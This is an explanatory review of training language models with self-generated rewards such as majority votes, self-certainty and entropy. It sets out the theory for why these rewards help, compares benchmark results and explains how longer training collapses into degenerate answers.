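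Like power sampling, rewards based on sequence log-probability or summed entropy favour short responses. Averaging over tokens removes this bias, but adding easily predicted text then raises a response's score. When Zhao and colleagues trained on sequence log-probability, responses shrank rapidly with the plain sum and became too long with the average.

### Intuitor

Zhao and colleagues' method, Intuitor, uses self-certainty as the only reward in GRPO. They trained base Qwen2.5 models on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, sampling seven responses per problem for the smaller models. They tested transfer to programming on LiveCodeBench, which involves writing working programs, and CRUXEval, which involves predicting a short program's output. All scores use greedy decoding.

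| Accuracy (%) | MATH-500 | GSM8K | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, untrained | 54.4 | 67.3 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Outcome RL | 63.6 | 82.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Majority-vote reward | 63.6 | 82.0 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Intuitor | 61.2 | 79.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 63.6 | 55.3 | 2.6 | 17.8 |
| Outcome RL | 75.0 | 82.9 | 20.0 | 53.8 |
| Intuitor | 75.0 | 87.3 | 19.0 | 57.4 |
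| Qwen2.5-14B, untrained | 67.4 | 75.1 | 22.0 | 49.1 |
| Outcome RL | 75.8 | 91.7 | 29.6 | 52.0 |
| Intuitor | 77.0 | 92.3 | 30.0 | 56.0 |

On mathematics, Intuitor comes within a few points of outcome RL on the 3-billion-parameter model and equals or beats it on the two larger models. The result was similar for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, whose MATH-500 score rose from 43.6% to 47.6% with Intuitor and to 49.4% with outcome RL.

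Zhao and colleagues also argue that Intuitor transfers better to other tasks because it rewards the whole response and not only the final answer. The evidence is mixed. Among the Qwen2.5 models, Intuitor clearly beats outcome RL on LiveCodeBench only with the two smallest, scoring 15.3% against 8.5% with 3 billion parameters and 9.9% against 5.6% with 1.5 billion. The 3-billion-parameter model's lead also depends on the strength of the KL penalty. Across four settings, its LiveCodeBench score with Intuitor ranged from 8.1% to 15.3%, while its MATH-500 score stayed between 59.8% and 61.8%. The main comparison uses the setting with the best LiveCodeBench score, but outcome RL had no similar search over settings. Some of the lead may also come from the Intuitor model attempting problems that the other model doesn't. In one example, the model trained with outcome RL returned only the placeholder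 "YOUR CODE HERE", while the Intuitor model explained its plan and wrote a program. On CRUXEval, Intuitor leads outcome RL by three to eight points on every model in the table except Qwen2.5-1.5B, where it trails by three.

Because Intuitor needs no final answer, Zhao and colleagues could also use it to train Qwen2.5-3B on 3,200 programming problems without running any tests on the code. The model's score rose to 15.3% on LiveCodeBench and to 57.2% on MATH-500, even though the training included no mathematics problems.

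Rewarding confidence may be most useful as preparation for outcome RL. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 67.2% on MATH-500 after one pass of Intuitor over MATH followed by one pass of outcome RL, compared with 64.4% after two passes of outcome RL. Averaging the two methods' advantages during a single pass gave 63.2%, slightly below outcome RL alone.

### Minimising entropy

Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, tested three ways of lowering a model's entropy. The first fine-tunes the model to directly lower the token entropy of responses it samples. The second uses reinforcement learning, with either the negative summed entropy or the sequence log-probability as the reward. The third leaves the weights unchanged and adjusts the token scores during decoding to make each distribution more peaked.

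*Rethinking Entropy Minimization in Test-Time Adaptation for Autoregressive Models* (2026) shows that two of these are halves of one update. With H_t for the token entropy at step t, the gradient of the model's total entropy is

∇H = E[(Σ_t H_t) · ∇ log π(response) + Σ_t ∇H_t]

The gradient's first term changes which responses the model writes, and the second makes the model's predictions more certain on text it has already written. LaTRO's gradient splits in the same way. Direct fine-tuning uses only the second term, and reinforcement learning on token entropy uses only the first. When the reward is sequence log-probability, the second term averages to zero, so reinforcement learning alone is enough.

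Agarwal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 35,000 mathematics questions and a separate model on 25,000 programming questions, with only four responses per question. They report that entropy rewards were competitive on most tasks with GRPO and RLOO baselines that used correct answers, and did better than them on LeetCode programming problems and two mathematics benchmarks. The gains on Llama-3.1-8B were smaller. They used a validation set to decide when to stop each RL run early, so the results do not show what happens if training on entropy continues.

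*One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning* reports substantial gains from just one unlabelled example and about ten updates. The 7-billion-parameter model was pretrained from scratch on text from which the researchers had removed benchmark material, so leaked test questions do not explain the gains.

*Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (Prabhudesai, Chen et al., 2025) introduces RENT, which rewards low average token entropy. RENT raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy from 76.2% to 82.3% on MATH-500 and from 11.0% to 27.0% on AIME 2024. A control run that rewarded only correct formatting of the answer reached 77.4% and 15.6%.

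As with TTRL, these runs trained on the test questions, except for GSM8K, where Prabhudesai and colleagues used the separate training set. The evidence for RENT is much weaker on GSM8K. Mistral-7B improved from 38.1% to 49.2%, but the other five models gained at most 1.1 points, and three of them did slightly better with the format reward. Most of those five already scored above 85%, so they had little room to improve.

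Prabhudesai and colleagues also compared rewards on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Over five benchmarks, RENT averaged 57.7%, TTRL 55.9% and Intuitor 55.5%. RENT's lead comes from the 30 problems of AIME 2024. On the other four benchmarks, TTRL averages 65.6% and RENT 65.4%, so the comparison gives little reason to prefer one to the other.

In their analysis of individual tokens, confidence in the last few tokens of a response correlated best with accuracy, and confidence in early tokens hardly correlated with it. Wang and Zhou's decoding score, which uses only the answer tokens, fits this pattern. An average over the whole response gives most of its weight to tokens whose confidence is a poor predictor of correctness.

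### Why average self-certainty stops helping

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* that as training with Intuitor continued, the accuracy of three models rose and then fell. With Qwen3-1.7B, average self-certainty increased from 55.0 to 61.5 between steps 30 and 80, while validation accuracy dropped from 73.4% to zero.

They suspected that the problem came from averaging self-certainty over a whole response. As training went on, self-certainty varied more from token to token, so a high average could hide uncertain passages. To find out which tokens mattered, they ranked the tokens in each response by self-certainty and trained separate models on different parts of the ranking. Rewarding only the most certain tenth produced quick gains followed by a steep decline. Rewarding the middle of the ranking led to a high peak, and rewarding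 the least certain tenth preserved more of the early gain, ending near 60% accuracy.

Selective internal feedback therefore compares responses along the whole ranking:

1. Sample eight responses and set aside any shorter than 550 tokens.
2. Sort each response's tokens by self-certainty and average the scores in ten windows of 100 tokens, spread from the most to the least certain.
3. Count one response as beating another if its average is higher in at least eight of the ten windows.
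4. Give a reward of 1 to any response that beats at least three quarters of the others, and 0 to the rest.
5. Skip the question if every response receives the same reward.

If all eight responses are long enough, a response must beat six of the other seven to earn a reward. Unlike in an average, a very high score in a few windows cannot outweigh low scores elsewhere.

Lu and colleagues trained on MATH and tested on 12 benchmarks in mathematics and science. They tested Intuitor, TTRL and outcome RL each at the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy, and choosing that checkpoint requires correct answers. They tested selective feedback at the end of training.

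| Average of 12 benchmarks (%) | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 24.7 | 24.0 | 39.2 |
| Intuitor | 24.9 | 34.5 | 43.5 |
| TTRL | 27.1 | 35.6 | 43.7 |
| Selective internal feedback | 26.2 | 39.2 | 45.3 |
| Outcome RL | 27.6 | 36.1 | 43.8 |

The method beats Intuitor on all three models despite that handicap. It also beats outcome RL on both Qwen models, but one short training run with shared settings is not enough to show that confidence is a better reward than correctness. The gains were also uneven, with Qwen3-1.7B improving on AIME from 10.0% to 17.3% but falling on GSM8K from 88.1% to 83.6%.

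Simpler changes did not have the same effect. Rewarding the two responses with the highest average self-certainty raised peak accuracy, but accuracy fell to 6.1% by the end of training. In another test, final accuracy was 62.7% for plain Intuitor, 65.2% for Intuitor with only the 550-token minimum added, and 72.7% for the full method, so most of the improvement came from comparing responses across windows and peers.

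Lu and colleagues trained on unlabelled test questions, as Zuo and colleagues did with TTRL, and raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score on MATH-500 from 50.0% to 69.3%. TTRL brought the same model to 73.0%. Its gain of 40 points looks twice as large mainly because Zuo and colleagues reported a lower score before training, 32.7%.

### Choosing a reward

| Method | Final answers | Responses per question | Suitable tasks |
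|---|---|---|---|
| TTRL | Must match exactly | 64 to vote, 32 to train | Short answers in a standard form |
| EMPO | Must be comparable in meaning | 7 for mathematics, 12 for other subjects | Short answers in any wording |
| Intuitor | Not needed | 7 for the smaller models | Also code and longer text |
| Entropy minimisation | Not needed | 4 | Also code and longer text |
| Selective internal feedback | Not needed | 8, with gains from as few as 4 | Responses of at least 550 tokens |

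For questions with short answers, a majority vote is the safer first choice. It did about as well as outcome RL on MATH in Zhao and colleagues' tests, and it came close to outcome RL on all three models in Lu and colleagues' tests. Its main drawback is that it needs many samples, because a vote among a few responses often ends in a tie or is won by chance. Confidence rewards score each response separately, but they still need a group to compute advantages, and a larger group can help. Doubling the group from seven responses to 14 raised Intuitor's MATH-500 score on Qwen2.5-3B from 61.2% to 64.4%.

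Voting is hard to apply to code, because two correct programs rarely look alike, and even harder to apply to essays. A confidence reward can score both, but its usefulness depends on whether the model is more confident in better responses. Zhao and colleagues found some encouraging evidence on AlpacaEval, where another language model compares responses to general requests. Training Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics raised its win rate from 4.5% to 12.8% with Intuitor and to 8.5% with outcome RL. By contrast, Agarwal and colleagues found that making a model more confident did not improve its predictions of an individual's value judgements, a task it did poorly on before the training.

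## Why a reward with no outside information can raise accuracy

When 12 wins a vote among a model's samples, the vote shows only that the model tends to answer 12, not whether 12 is right. Yet training on such votes brought several models close to the performance of outcome RL. This seems to contradict the data-processing inequality, a theorem in information theory implying that a model cannot learn anything new about the world by processing its own output.

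There are two main explanations. The sharpening account is that training makes the model's most common answer to each question even more common, which raises accuracy on questions where that answer is right. The batch account is that each training step combines so many questions that the effects of wrong labels mostly cancel out.

### Sharpening one question at a time

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out what majority-vote training does to a single question under ideal conditions. Each round of training maximises

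average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_k)

where the reward is 1 for responses that reach the majority answer and 0 for the rest, π_k is the model at the start of the round, and β is the weight of the penalty for moving away from it. The best solution multiplies the probability of every majority response by e^(1/β), then rescales all the probabilities to sum to one. If the majority answer starts the round with probability p, it ends with

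p′ = p · e^(1/β) / (p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

With β = 1, one round raises the probability of an answer, right or wrong, from 0.40 to 1.087 / (1.087 + 0.60), or 0.64. Two more rounds raise it to 0.83 and then 0.93.

Accuracy can still rise overall. Suppose that on six of ten questions the right answer is the most common one, with probability 0.40. On the other four, a wrong answer has probability 0.40 and the right one has 0.20.

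| Round | Majority answer | Right answer, where the majority is wrong | Accuracy over ten questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.40 | 0.20 | 32% |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.12 | 43% |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.06 | 52% |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.02 | 57% |
| Limit | 1 | 0 | 60% |

The 60% limit is the accuracy the untrained model would reach by voting over unlimited samples. On this account, training only lets a single response match the accuracy that previously required a vote, without adding any information.

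#### The convergence theorem

He and colleagues prove that the majority answer's probability converges to 1 if the majority answer never changes and every update makes progress. Real training takes only one gradient step per round, which covers part of the distance from p to p′. The proof requires every step to cover at least some fixed fraction of that distance, so the remaining gap, 1 − p, shrinks geometrically. This requirement is stronger than the second assumption as stated, which requires only that the probability keep rising and would allow it to level off below 1. If every round reaches p′, the factor by which each round multiplies the gap approaches e^(−1/β), or 0.37 at β = 1.

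Whether the majority answer's probability converges to 1 also depends on the penalty measuring drift from the current model. If the penalty always pulled towards the original model, that probability would stop at 0.64 in the example. The idealised update does not change the relative probabilities of the responses that reach the majority answer, so it does not favour sound reasoning over flawed reasoning that happens to reach the same answer.

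To check the theorem, He and colleagues trained on four MATH-500 problems, one at a time, with 1,024 samples per step. For each problem, the answer that was most common at the start rose from 7–15% of the samples to 98.5–99.8% after 50 steps, without losing its lead.

Yang, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Co-RL*, reach a similar result without assuming that the majority stays fixed. They consider a question with two possible answers, which the model gets right with probability p. By their formula for the expected GRPO update with three samples per question, p changes at a rate proportional to p²(1 − p)²(2p − 1). This rate is positive when p is above one half and negative when it is below, so a model that is right 51% of the time drifts towards always being right, while one at 49% drifts towards always being wrong.

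Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, calculate how quickly a majority vote converges on the model's preferred answer as samples are added, whether or not that answer is right. With two possible answers and an odd number m of samples, the chance that the vote misses the preferred answer is at most exp(−2m(p − ½)²), where p is the probability that a single sample gives that answer. If the model is right 40% of the time, a vote over 255 samples has at most a 0.6% chance of picking the right answer.

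### Coverage

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, explain why sharpening does not violate the data-processing inequality. They argue that the model already has the information but lacks computation. A model can quickly compute the probability of a given response, but finding its most probable response is NP-hard in the worst case, which means that nobody knows an efficient general method. The model may therefore give a good response a higher probability than the alternatives and still rarely write it. Training does the search in advance and stores the result in the weights.

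In their general definition, sharpening moves probability towards responses that score highly on any self-reward. For majority voting, a response's score is the total probability of its final answer. Their theorems use a simpler score, the log-probability of the whole response, and the amount of sampling required depends on a coverage coefficient:

C = average over questions x of 1 / π(y* | x)

Here y* is the base model's most probable response to x. If y* has probability 1/100 on every question, C is 100. If y* has probability 1/2 on half the questions and 1/1,000 on the other half, C is 501, and almost all of that comes from the half with poor coverage.

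Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples responses and reads their probabilities needs a number of samples proportional to C/ε², apart from logarithmic factors. Here ε is the share of questions on which the trained model gives y* at most half the probability. One half is a useful threshold because greedy decoding is certain to produce y* when its probability is higher than that. Fine-tuning on the most probable of N samples comes close to this minimum number of samples. Reinforcement learning that explores unusual responses can avoid the dependence on C, but the proof requires a model class with suitable structure, and the worked example is far simpler than a language model.

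These theorems concern reaching the most probable response, but whether that response is correct is an empirical question. Huang and colleagues found that correct responses tended to have higher probabilities than wrong ones in every combination of model and task they examined. After they fine-tuned Phi-3.5-mini on the most probable of 50 responses to each question, its accuracy exceeded greedy decoding by 19% on MATH and 12% on ProntoQA, a logic test, but by only 2% on GSM8K. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they come from the best checkpoint of each run. Choosing the most probable response sometimes lowered accuracy, either because the model was weak or because the chosen responses tended to be too short to contain any reasoning.

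### The gap between generating and verifying

Sharpening can help only if the model's score separates good responses from bad ones. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure this with the generation-verification gap:

gap = accuracy of the responses the model keeps − accuracy of all its responses

Suppose 40 of 100 responses are right, and the model approves 50 of the 100, including 30 that are right. The gap is 60% − 40%, or 20 points. The relative gap divides this by the 60 points of possible improvement, which gives one third.

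Song and colleagues measured the gap in Qwen, Llama and Yi models that had only been pretrained. When the models reasoned in writing before scoring a response, the relative gap on mathematics grew with the computation used in pretraining. The smallest models had almost no gap, or a negative one.

Results on other tasks show that the gap depends on both the task and the model's size. Checking a completed Sudoku grid is much easier in principle than filling one in, but on 4 × 4 puzzles only the largest models benefited. Qwen2-72B solved 8.8% of the puzzles, and filtering its responses added 17 points, while the 7-billion-parameter version gained nothing. On trivia questions, where recognising the right answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it, the gap stayed below one point at every size, although the largest model answered 41% correctly.

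The gap also fell almost to zero within two or three rounds of self-training on GSM8K, and pass@k fell at large k. Sharpening should produce this result, since each round moves probability towards responses the model already scores highly and leaves less to gain from using that score.

### Why wrong labels can cancel out

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) point out in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that after TTRL training, a model's single responses were more accurate than the untrained model's vote, which could not happen if sharpening were the whole explanation. They argue that the sharpening account is wrong to treat each question separately, because all questions share the same weights and a training step adds up the gradients from a whole batch. Across three models, with batches of 64 or 128 questions, a question's own gradient caused between 0.09% and 0.83% of the change in the model's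 output on that question. This measure grows with the square of the step, which makes the effect look smaller than it is. In terms of step size, the percentages correspond to roughly 3–9%, but the rest of the batch still matters far more than a question's own label.

In the first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, 76 questions had a wrong majority answer. Wilson and colleagues calculated that the majority-vote update would still make correct responses more likely on 82% of them. Nearly all of that increase came from the other questions in the batch, and it was as large as it would have been with true labels for every question.

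#### Shrinkage and misdirection

Let G_true be the update from a batch labelled with reference answers and G_vote the update from the same responses labelled by majority vote. Then

G_vote = (1 − s) · G_true + M

where M is at right angles to G_true. The number s is the shrinkage, and it acts like a lower learning rate. The length of M relative to G_true is the misdirection, R, which turns the update away from the right direction.

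Misdirection depends on whether errors from different questions point the same way. Suppose each question in a batch adds 1 unit to the true update, and a quarter of the questions have wrong labels that each add a sideways error of 4 units. With 256 questions, the true update has length 256. If the 64 errors point in unrelated directions, they add up like a random walk, to √64 × 4 = 32 units, and R is 0.125. With 1,024 questions, R falls to 0.0625. But if all the errors point the same way, they add up to 256 units in the smaller batch and 1,024 in the larger one, so R is 1 in both.

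The general formula is

R² = ε · a² · [1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e] / [1 + (B − 1)ρ_g]

where B is the number of questions, ε the share with wrong labels, a the typical length of an error relative to a true-answer gradient, and ρ_e and ρ_g the average alignment between questions of the errors and of the true-answer gradients. If ρ_e is zero, R approaches zero in large batches for any ε. If ρ_e is positive, R cannot fall below ε · a · √(ρ_e / ρ_g), however large the batch.

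On Qwen3-4B-Base, ρ_g was 0.022 on questions where the majority answer was correct and 0.0066 on the rest. The vote's errors had an alignment of 0.0004 and 0.0002, about the same as for a random reward. In batches of more than roughly 40 to 50 questions, the shared part of the true-answer gradients outweighs the part specific to each question.

#### Flipping rewards at random

Random errors are the simplest case. If each reward r of 0 or 1 flips independently with probability ε, its expected value becomes

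(1 − ε)r + ε(1 − r) = (1 − 2ε)r + ε

The constant ε disappears when training subtracts the group's average reward, which leaves an expected update of (1 − 2ε) · G_true. With 30% of the rewards flipped, the expected update points in the same direction but is 0.4 times as long, and with 50% flipped it is zero.

### Tests on five models

A wrong majority vote mislabels a whole group of responses, so the errors are not independent. Wilson and colleagues therefore measured the updates directly. They stored a compressed gradient for every response and calculated the update each reward would produce from the same responses. Even when the reward uses the true answers, updates from different questions differ considerably, so they used the cosine between two such updates (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle) as the benchmark.

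| Model | True answers against true answers | Votes against true answers | Corrected for sampling noise (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 (0.988–1.006) |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 (0.965–1.043) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 (0.968–1.021) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 (0.921–1.072) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 (0.940–1.073) |

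The last column estimates the cosine for an unlimited batch, and sampling error can push the estimate above 1. On all five models, the votes and the true answers appear to point in the same direction, though the Llama intervals allow an angle of about 20 degrees between them.

The table leaves out questions whose responses were all right or all wrong, where a vote can produce an update but outcome RL cannot. When Wilson and colleagues included these questions for Qwen3-4B-Base, the corrected cosine was 0.985, and its interval still contained 1. But misdirection in the actual batch rose from 0.43 to 0.75 times the length of the true update, so the main comparison understates the noise in real training steps.

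#### Errors that follow a shared rule

On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, Wilson and colleagues also flipped true rewards in two ways. In the first, they picked which responses to flip at random. In the second, they applied the same rule to every question, marking the longest correct responses wrong and the shortest incorrect ones right.

| Share of rewards flipped | Cosine with the true update, random flips | Cosine, shared rule |
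|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Under the shared rule, errors accumulate because they all favour short responses. At 30%, the update points slightly away from the true one. A confidence reward also has a bias that applies to every question. After a correction for response length, Intuitor's reward had a cosine of 0.94–0.97 on the Qwen models and only 0.76–0.79 on the Llama models.

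### Where training on true answers still leads

Wilson and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice on the same questions, once on votes and once on true answers. After 20 steps, single-response accuracy on MATH-500 was up 23.7 points from training on votes and 26.2 points from training on true answers. When the answer was instead chosen by a vote over 64 responses, accuracy rose from 74.7% to only 77.2% after training on votes, compared with 84.5% after training on true answers. Training on votes thus mainly made single responses agree more often with answers that were already winning the vote, as the sharpening account predicts. Training on true answers also changed which answers won.

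The lead of true answers over votes as a reward does not seem to be a fluke of one run. On the 134 hardest problems after ten steps, voting accuracy averaged 59.0% across two runs rewarded with true answers and 54.1% across two runs rewarded with votes. Runs with the same reward differed by at most one point. Doubling the batch to 512 questions did not clearly close the gap, so small batches are probably not the cause.

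A more likely cause is that small errors accumulate from step to step. Between steps 3 and 11, the vote's errors at different steps had an average cosine of 0.030, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.400 for the true-answer gradients, so the errors added up slightly faster than a random walk. In the run trained on votes, the gap between the vote-based reward and true accuracy grew from 9 to 15 points as the model gave its wrong majority answers more consistently. The gap stayed at 9–10 points in the other run.

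### How the two accounts fit together

The accounts conflict over what happens to a question whose majority answer is wrong. The convergence theorem assumes that the majority answer never changes, but updates from other questions can change it. Of the 134 hardest MATH-500 problems, 66 had a wrong majority before training. After 20 steps of training on votes, 13 of the 66 (20%) had a correct majority, although almost none of these problems were in the training data. Wilson and colleagues would expect 7% from resampling alone. The sharpening theorem can't explain this change because it treats each question's answers as unaffected by other questions.

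The accounts are compatible if they describe different conditions. He and colleagues checked their theorem by training repeatedly on one problem, with no other questions to outweigh its label, while Wilson and colleagues studied a short run with large batches of varied questions. The two effects can also occur together. When He and colleagues trained a model on 32 problems whose majority answers were almost all wrong, the model settled on wrong answers to those problems, but its accuracy on other benchmarks rose.

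#### Misconceptions shared across questions

The two accounts differ on how systematic mistakes affect training. Suppose a model tends to answer that a 20% price rise followed by a 20% cut restores the original price, when the result is 4% lower. On the sharpening account, the damage depends on the vote on each question, because training reinforces the mistake wherever it wins. On the batch account, it depends on how many such questions a batch contains. A few among hundreds of unrelated questions might do little harm. If there are many, their errors push training in the same direction, so larger batches do not help, and the mistake could spread to similar questions that the model used to answer correctly.

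Wilson and colleagues' evidence for the batch prediction comes from the artificial length rule, because they did not train on a natural misconception. Wang and colleagues point out that a decisive wrong majority looks as reliable as a correct one, so strong agreement would not reveal the problem.

Labels from another model may help. Yang and colleagues train several models together and reward each one for matching another's majority answer. Before training, models from different families shared fewer errors than models from the same family, and cross-family pairs reached higher accuracy for most of the run. The method cannot correct a misconception that both models hold.

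## How self-scored training collapses and how to catch it

Most of the gains described so far come from short runs, or from checkpoints that researchers chose while accuracy was still high. If training continues, the self-reward usually keeps rising after accuracy has started to fall. Researchers call this collapse, and it looks like progress to anyone who tracks only the self-reward.

### Early gains, then decline

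He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a pretrained-only model, on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 competition problems. They tested it on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and the easier AMC 2023. With a majority-vote reward, accuracy at first matched or exceeded that of outcome RL on the same problems. Later, the reward kept rising while test accuracy fell.

He and colleagues tried five self-rewards and varied the temperature, batch settings, KL penalty and number of samples. Nearly every setting eventually failed. Combining the most stable choices only postponed collapse to about step 1,000, or roughly four passes through the data. They conclude that collapse is inevitable. That is a strong claim to rest largely on one small model, and in their own tuning runs, self-certainty with a KL penalty did not collapse within its single pass through the data.

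The pattern does appear in larger models. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a majority-vote reward. On the DAPO dataset, accuracy peaked after 400–600 steps at about 75% of outcome RL's final performance and then fell, while outcome RL kept improving. Training on 12,000 MATH problems kept pace with outcome RL for longer but collapsed after more than two passes through the data. Qwen3-14B-Base also collapsed on DAPO.

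### What each failure looks like

| Self-reward | Typical failure in the runs of He and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Majority vote, self-certainty | Accuracy declines gradually, with no full collapse in the first pass |
| Sequence probability | Responses become very short |
| Token entropy, average log-probability | Responses fill up with repeated text |

These failures match the length biases described earlier, with unaveraged scores favouring short responses and averaged scores favouring padding. However, *No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that response length sometimes dropped suddenly in other runs with averaged rewards, so averaging does not always lead to longer responses.

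Training with majority voting led to a more extreme collapse. After 1,200 steps on DAPO, the model that Shafayat and colleagues trained answered 1 to every problem. When asked how many positive perfect squares below 2,023 are divisible by 5, it wrote "espionage" and then the answer 1 (the correct answer is 8). It earned the full reward because all its samples agreed. The self-reward and the KL divergence from the starting model had both jumped just as accuracy fell.

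*Co-rewarding* (2025) compares models before and after they collapse on mathematics. Training on self-certainty or entropy also lowered their scores on code and MMLU-Pro, while training on majority votes barely changed them. The paper's explanation is that voting corrupts the final answer but leaves the reasoning mostly intact. This explanation can hold only for the earlier stages of collapse, because the model that wrote "espionage" had lost its reasoning too.

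### Why more questions can make things worse

The convergence theorem predicts that the model settles on its majority answer to each question. When He and colleagues trained on 25 MATH-500 problems one at a time, rewarding average log-probability, the results mostly matched this prediction. Training corrected two wrong answers and made one right answer wrong, and on the other 22 problems it only made the model more confident in its initial answer. Neither the theorem nor this experiment explains why a model would give the same answer to different questions.

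Whether training collapses depends heavily on the number of training questions. He et al. trained on random subsets of DAPO for 600 steps, with 32 questions per step. Runs on 32 or 128 questions stayed stable, while runs on 512 or more collapsed. The model saw each question 600 times in the 32-question run and about once in the 16,384-question run, so repetition evidently does not cause collapse.

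He et al. suggest that training on a small set of questions changes the model only locally. After 600 steps, the KL divergence from the starting model was 0.057 with 32 questions and about twice that with 512. This twofold difference is weak support, since the drift could just as easily be a result of collapse as its cause.

Shafayat and colleagues offer a simpler explanation. With few questions, the model's sampled answers to each one soon agree, so all the advantages become zero and training stops by itself. With many questions, the samples still disagree on some of them, so training continues until the model learns to earn the reward by giving the same answer to every question. This explanation fits the 32-question run, in which the self-reward quickly approached 1 while accuracy held up.

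Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, turns the idea of a shared answer into a model with N questions and two possible answers to each. Question i has log-odds z_i = u_i + λv, where u_i affects only that question, v affects all of them, and λ is the strength of the shared part. On average, majority-vote training changes the log-odds at the rate

(η/N) · F(z_i) + ηλ² · (average of F over all questions)

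where η is the step size and F is the push from the vote. The first term makes each question settle on its own answer, and it shrinks as N grows. The second moves all questions towards the same answer and does not shrink. If half the questions lean each way, the pushes cancel and the second term is zero, but random sampling soon upsets the balance. With votes among three samples, a small imbalance grows while most questions are undecided, which here means that the leading answer has a probability below 0.79. More questions take longer to settle, so the imbalance has longer to grow.

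In one set of simulations, collapse became likely above about 536 questions. Changing λ moved this threshold anywhere from 60 to 5,750, so its resemblance to the boundary in the DAPO runs is not evidence for the theory. A better test used a small Transformer that judged which of two groups of digits had the larger sum. The model never collapsed when its design removed the shared direction, and nearly always collapsed when Ding added a strong one back. But 17 of 42 runs collapsed in a setting where the theory predicted almost no growth, and Ding did not test a pretrained language model. The theory also implies that larger groups of samples make collapse less likely, but He and colleagues found that they brought it on sooner.

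Whatever the cause, the result supports adapting a model to a small target set. When He and colleagues trained on the 40 problems of AMC 2023, accuracy on those problems rose and didn't fall back, and accuracy on AIME 2024 improved too. But the limit of 128 questions is not general, since Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 919 old AIME problems for ten passes, or about 570 steps, without collapse. Even when training is stable, a model can settle permanently on wrong answers.

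### Which models gain, and for how long

Zhang and colleagues trained several models on MATH with three confidence rewards. The table shows the results for self-certainty.

| MATH-500 accuracy (%) | Step 0 | Step 20 | Step 40 | Step 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.4 | 58.3 | 52.6 | 45.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 63.6 | 62.1 | 59.1 | 49.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.2 | 63.0 | 64.6 | 67.0 |

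The pretrained-only Qwen2.5-3B gained for about 20 steps, while its instruction-tuned version declined from the start. Most of the early gain was in formatting. On MATH-500, the number of responses in the wrong format fell from 67 to 3 over those 20 steps, but the number of right answers in any format went from 291 to 289. By step 40 it was down to 261. (The published total is 235, but the individual counts add up to 261, so the totals for right and wrong answers appear to have been swapped.)

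Zhang and colleagues attribute the later decline to overconfidence. The model used words such as "but" and "wait" less often, and these words often introduce a check or a change of approach. They also averaged the weights of the pretrained and instruction-tuned models in different proportions and found that mixtures with higher initial entropy gained more.

A model's starting entropy does not predict how long its gains last. In majority-vote training by He and colleagues, Qwen2.5-1.5B started with higher entropy than DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a related model fine-tuned on reasoning text. But the reward accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the share of responses whose self-reward matches the true reward, fell almost to zero by step 200, while that of the fine-tuned model stayed above 80%. Among Llama models, the one that had only been pretrained failed first and the instruction-tuned one failed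 last.

Instruction tuning may therefore matter less than whether the model has a fault that confidence training can fix. Zhang and colleagues list Qwen3-1.7B as a base model, but that is the name of the instruction-tuned release. Its score rose from 58.7% to 74.8% in 40 steps with an entropy reward. In their examples, the model before this training found the right answer but kept checking it until it ran out of tokens, and training made it finish sooner.

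### When an exploration bonus helps

One proposed remedy is to give extra reward to answers that are rare in the group. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, calculate how large this bonus must be to prevent collapse. They use "collapse" to mean that nearly all the samples for a question give the same answer, even if that answer is right.

For a single question, they find two thresholds for the strength of exploration. Below the lower one, the samples end up concentrated on one answer. Above the upper one, the samples spread out even if they start concentrated. Between the two, the outcome depends on the starting point, so exploration strong enough to prevent concentration may be too weak to reverse it. For majority voting with groups of 16 and ten possible answers, the thresholds are 0.36 and 0.77 when exploration comes from a term that pulls the answers towards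 equal probability.

The effect of a bonus also depends on whether it is added before or after rewards are normalized. If seven of eight samples agree and each response receives a bonus of −c · log(the share of samples with its answer), the seven each earn 1 + 0.13c and the eighth earns 2.08c. The rare answer gets the higher reward if c exceeds 1/log 7, or 0.514. For a group of G samples in which all but one agree, the threshold is 1/log(G − 1). GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, here 0.33, so a bonus added after that division has to offset a reward gap of about 3 instead of 1. Reversing concentration then takes a coefficient of 1.55, and preventing it takes about 1.38.

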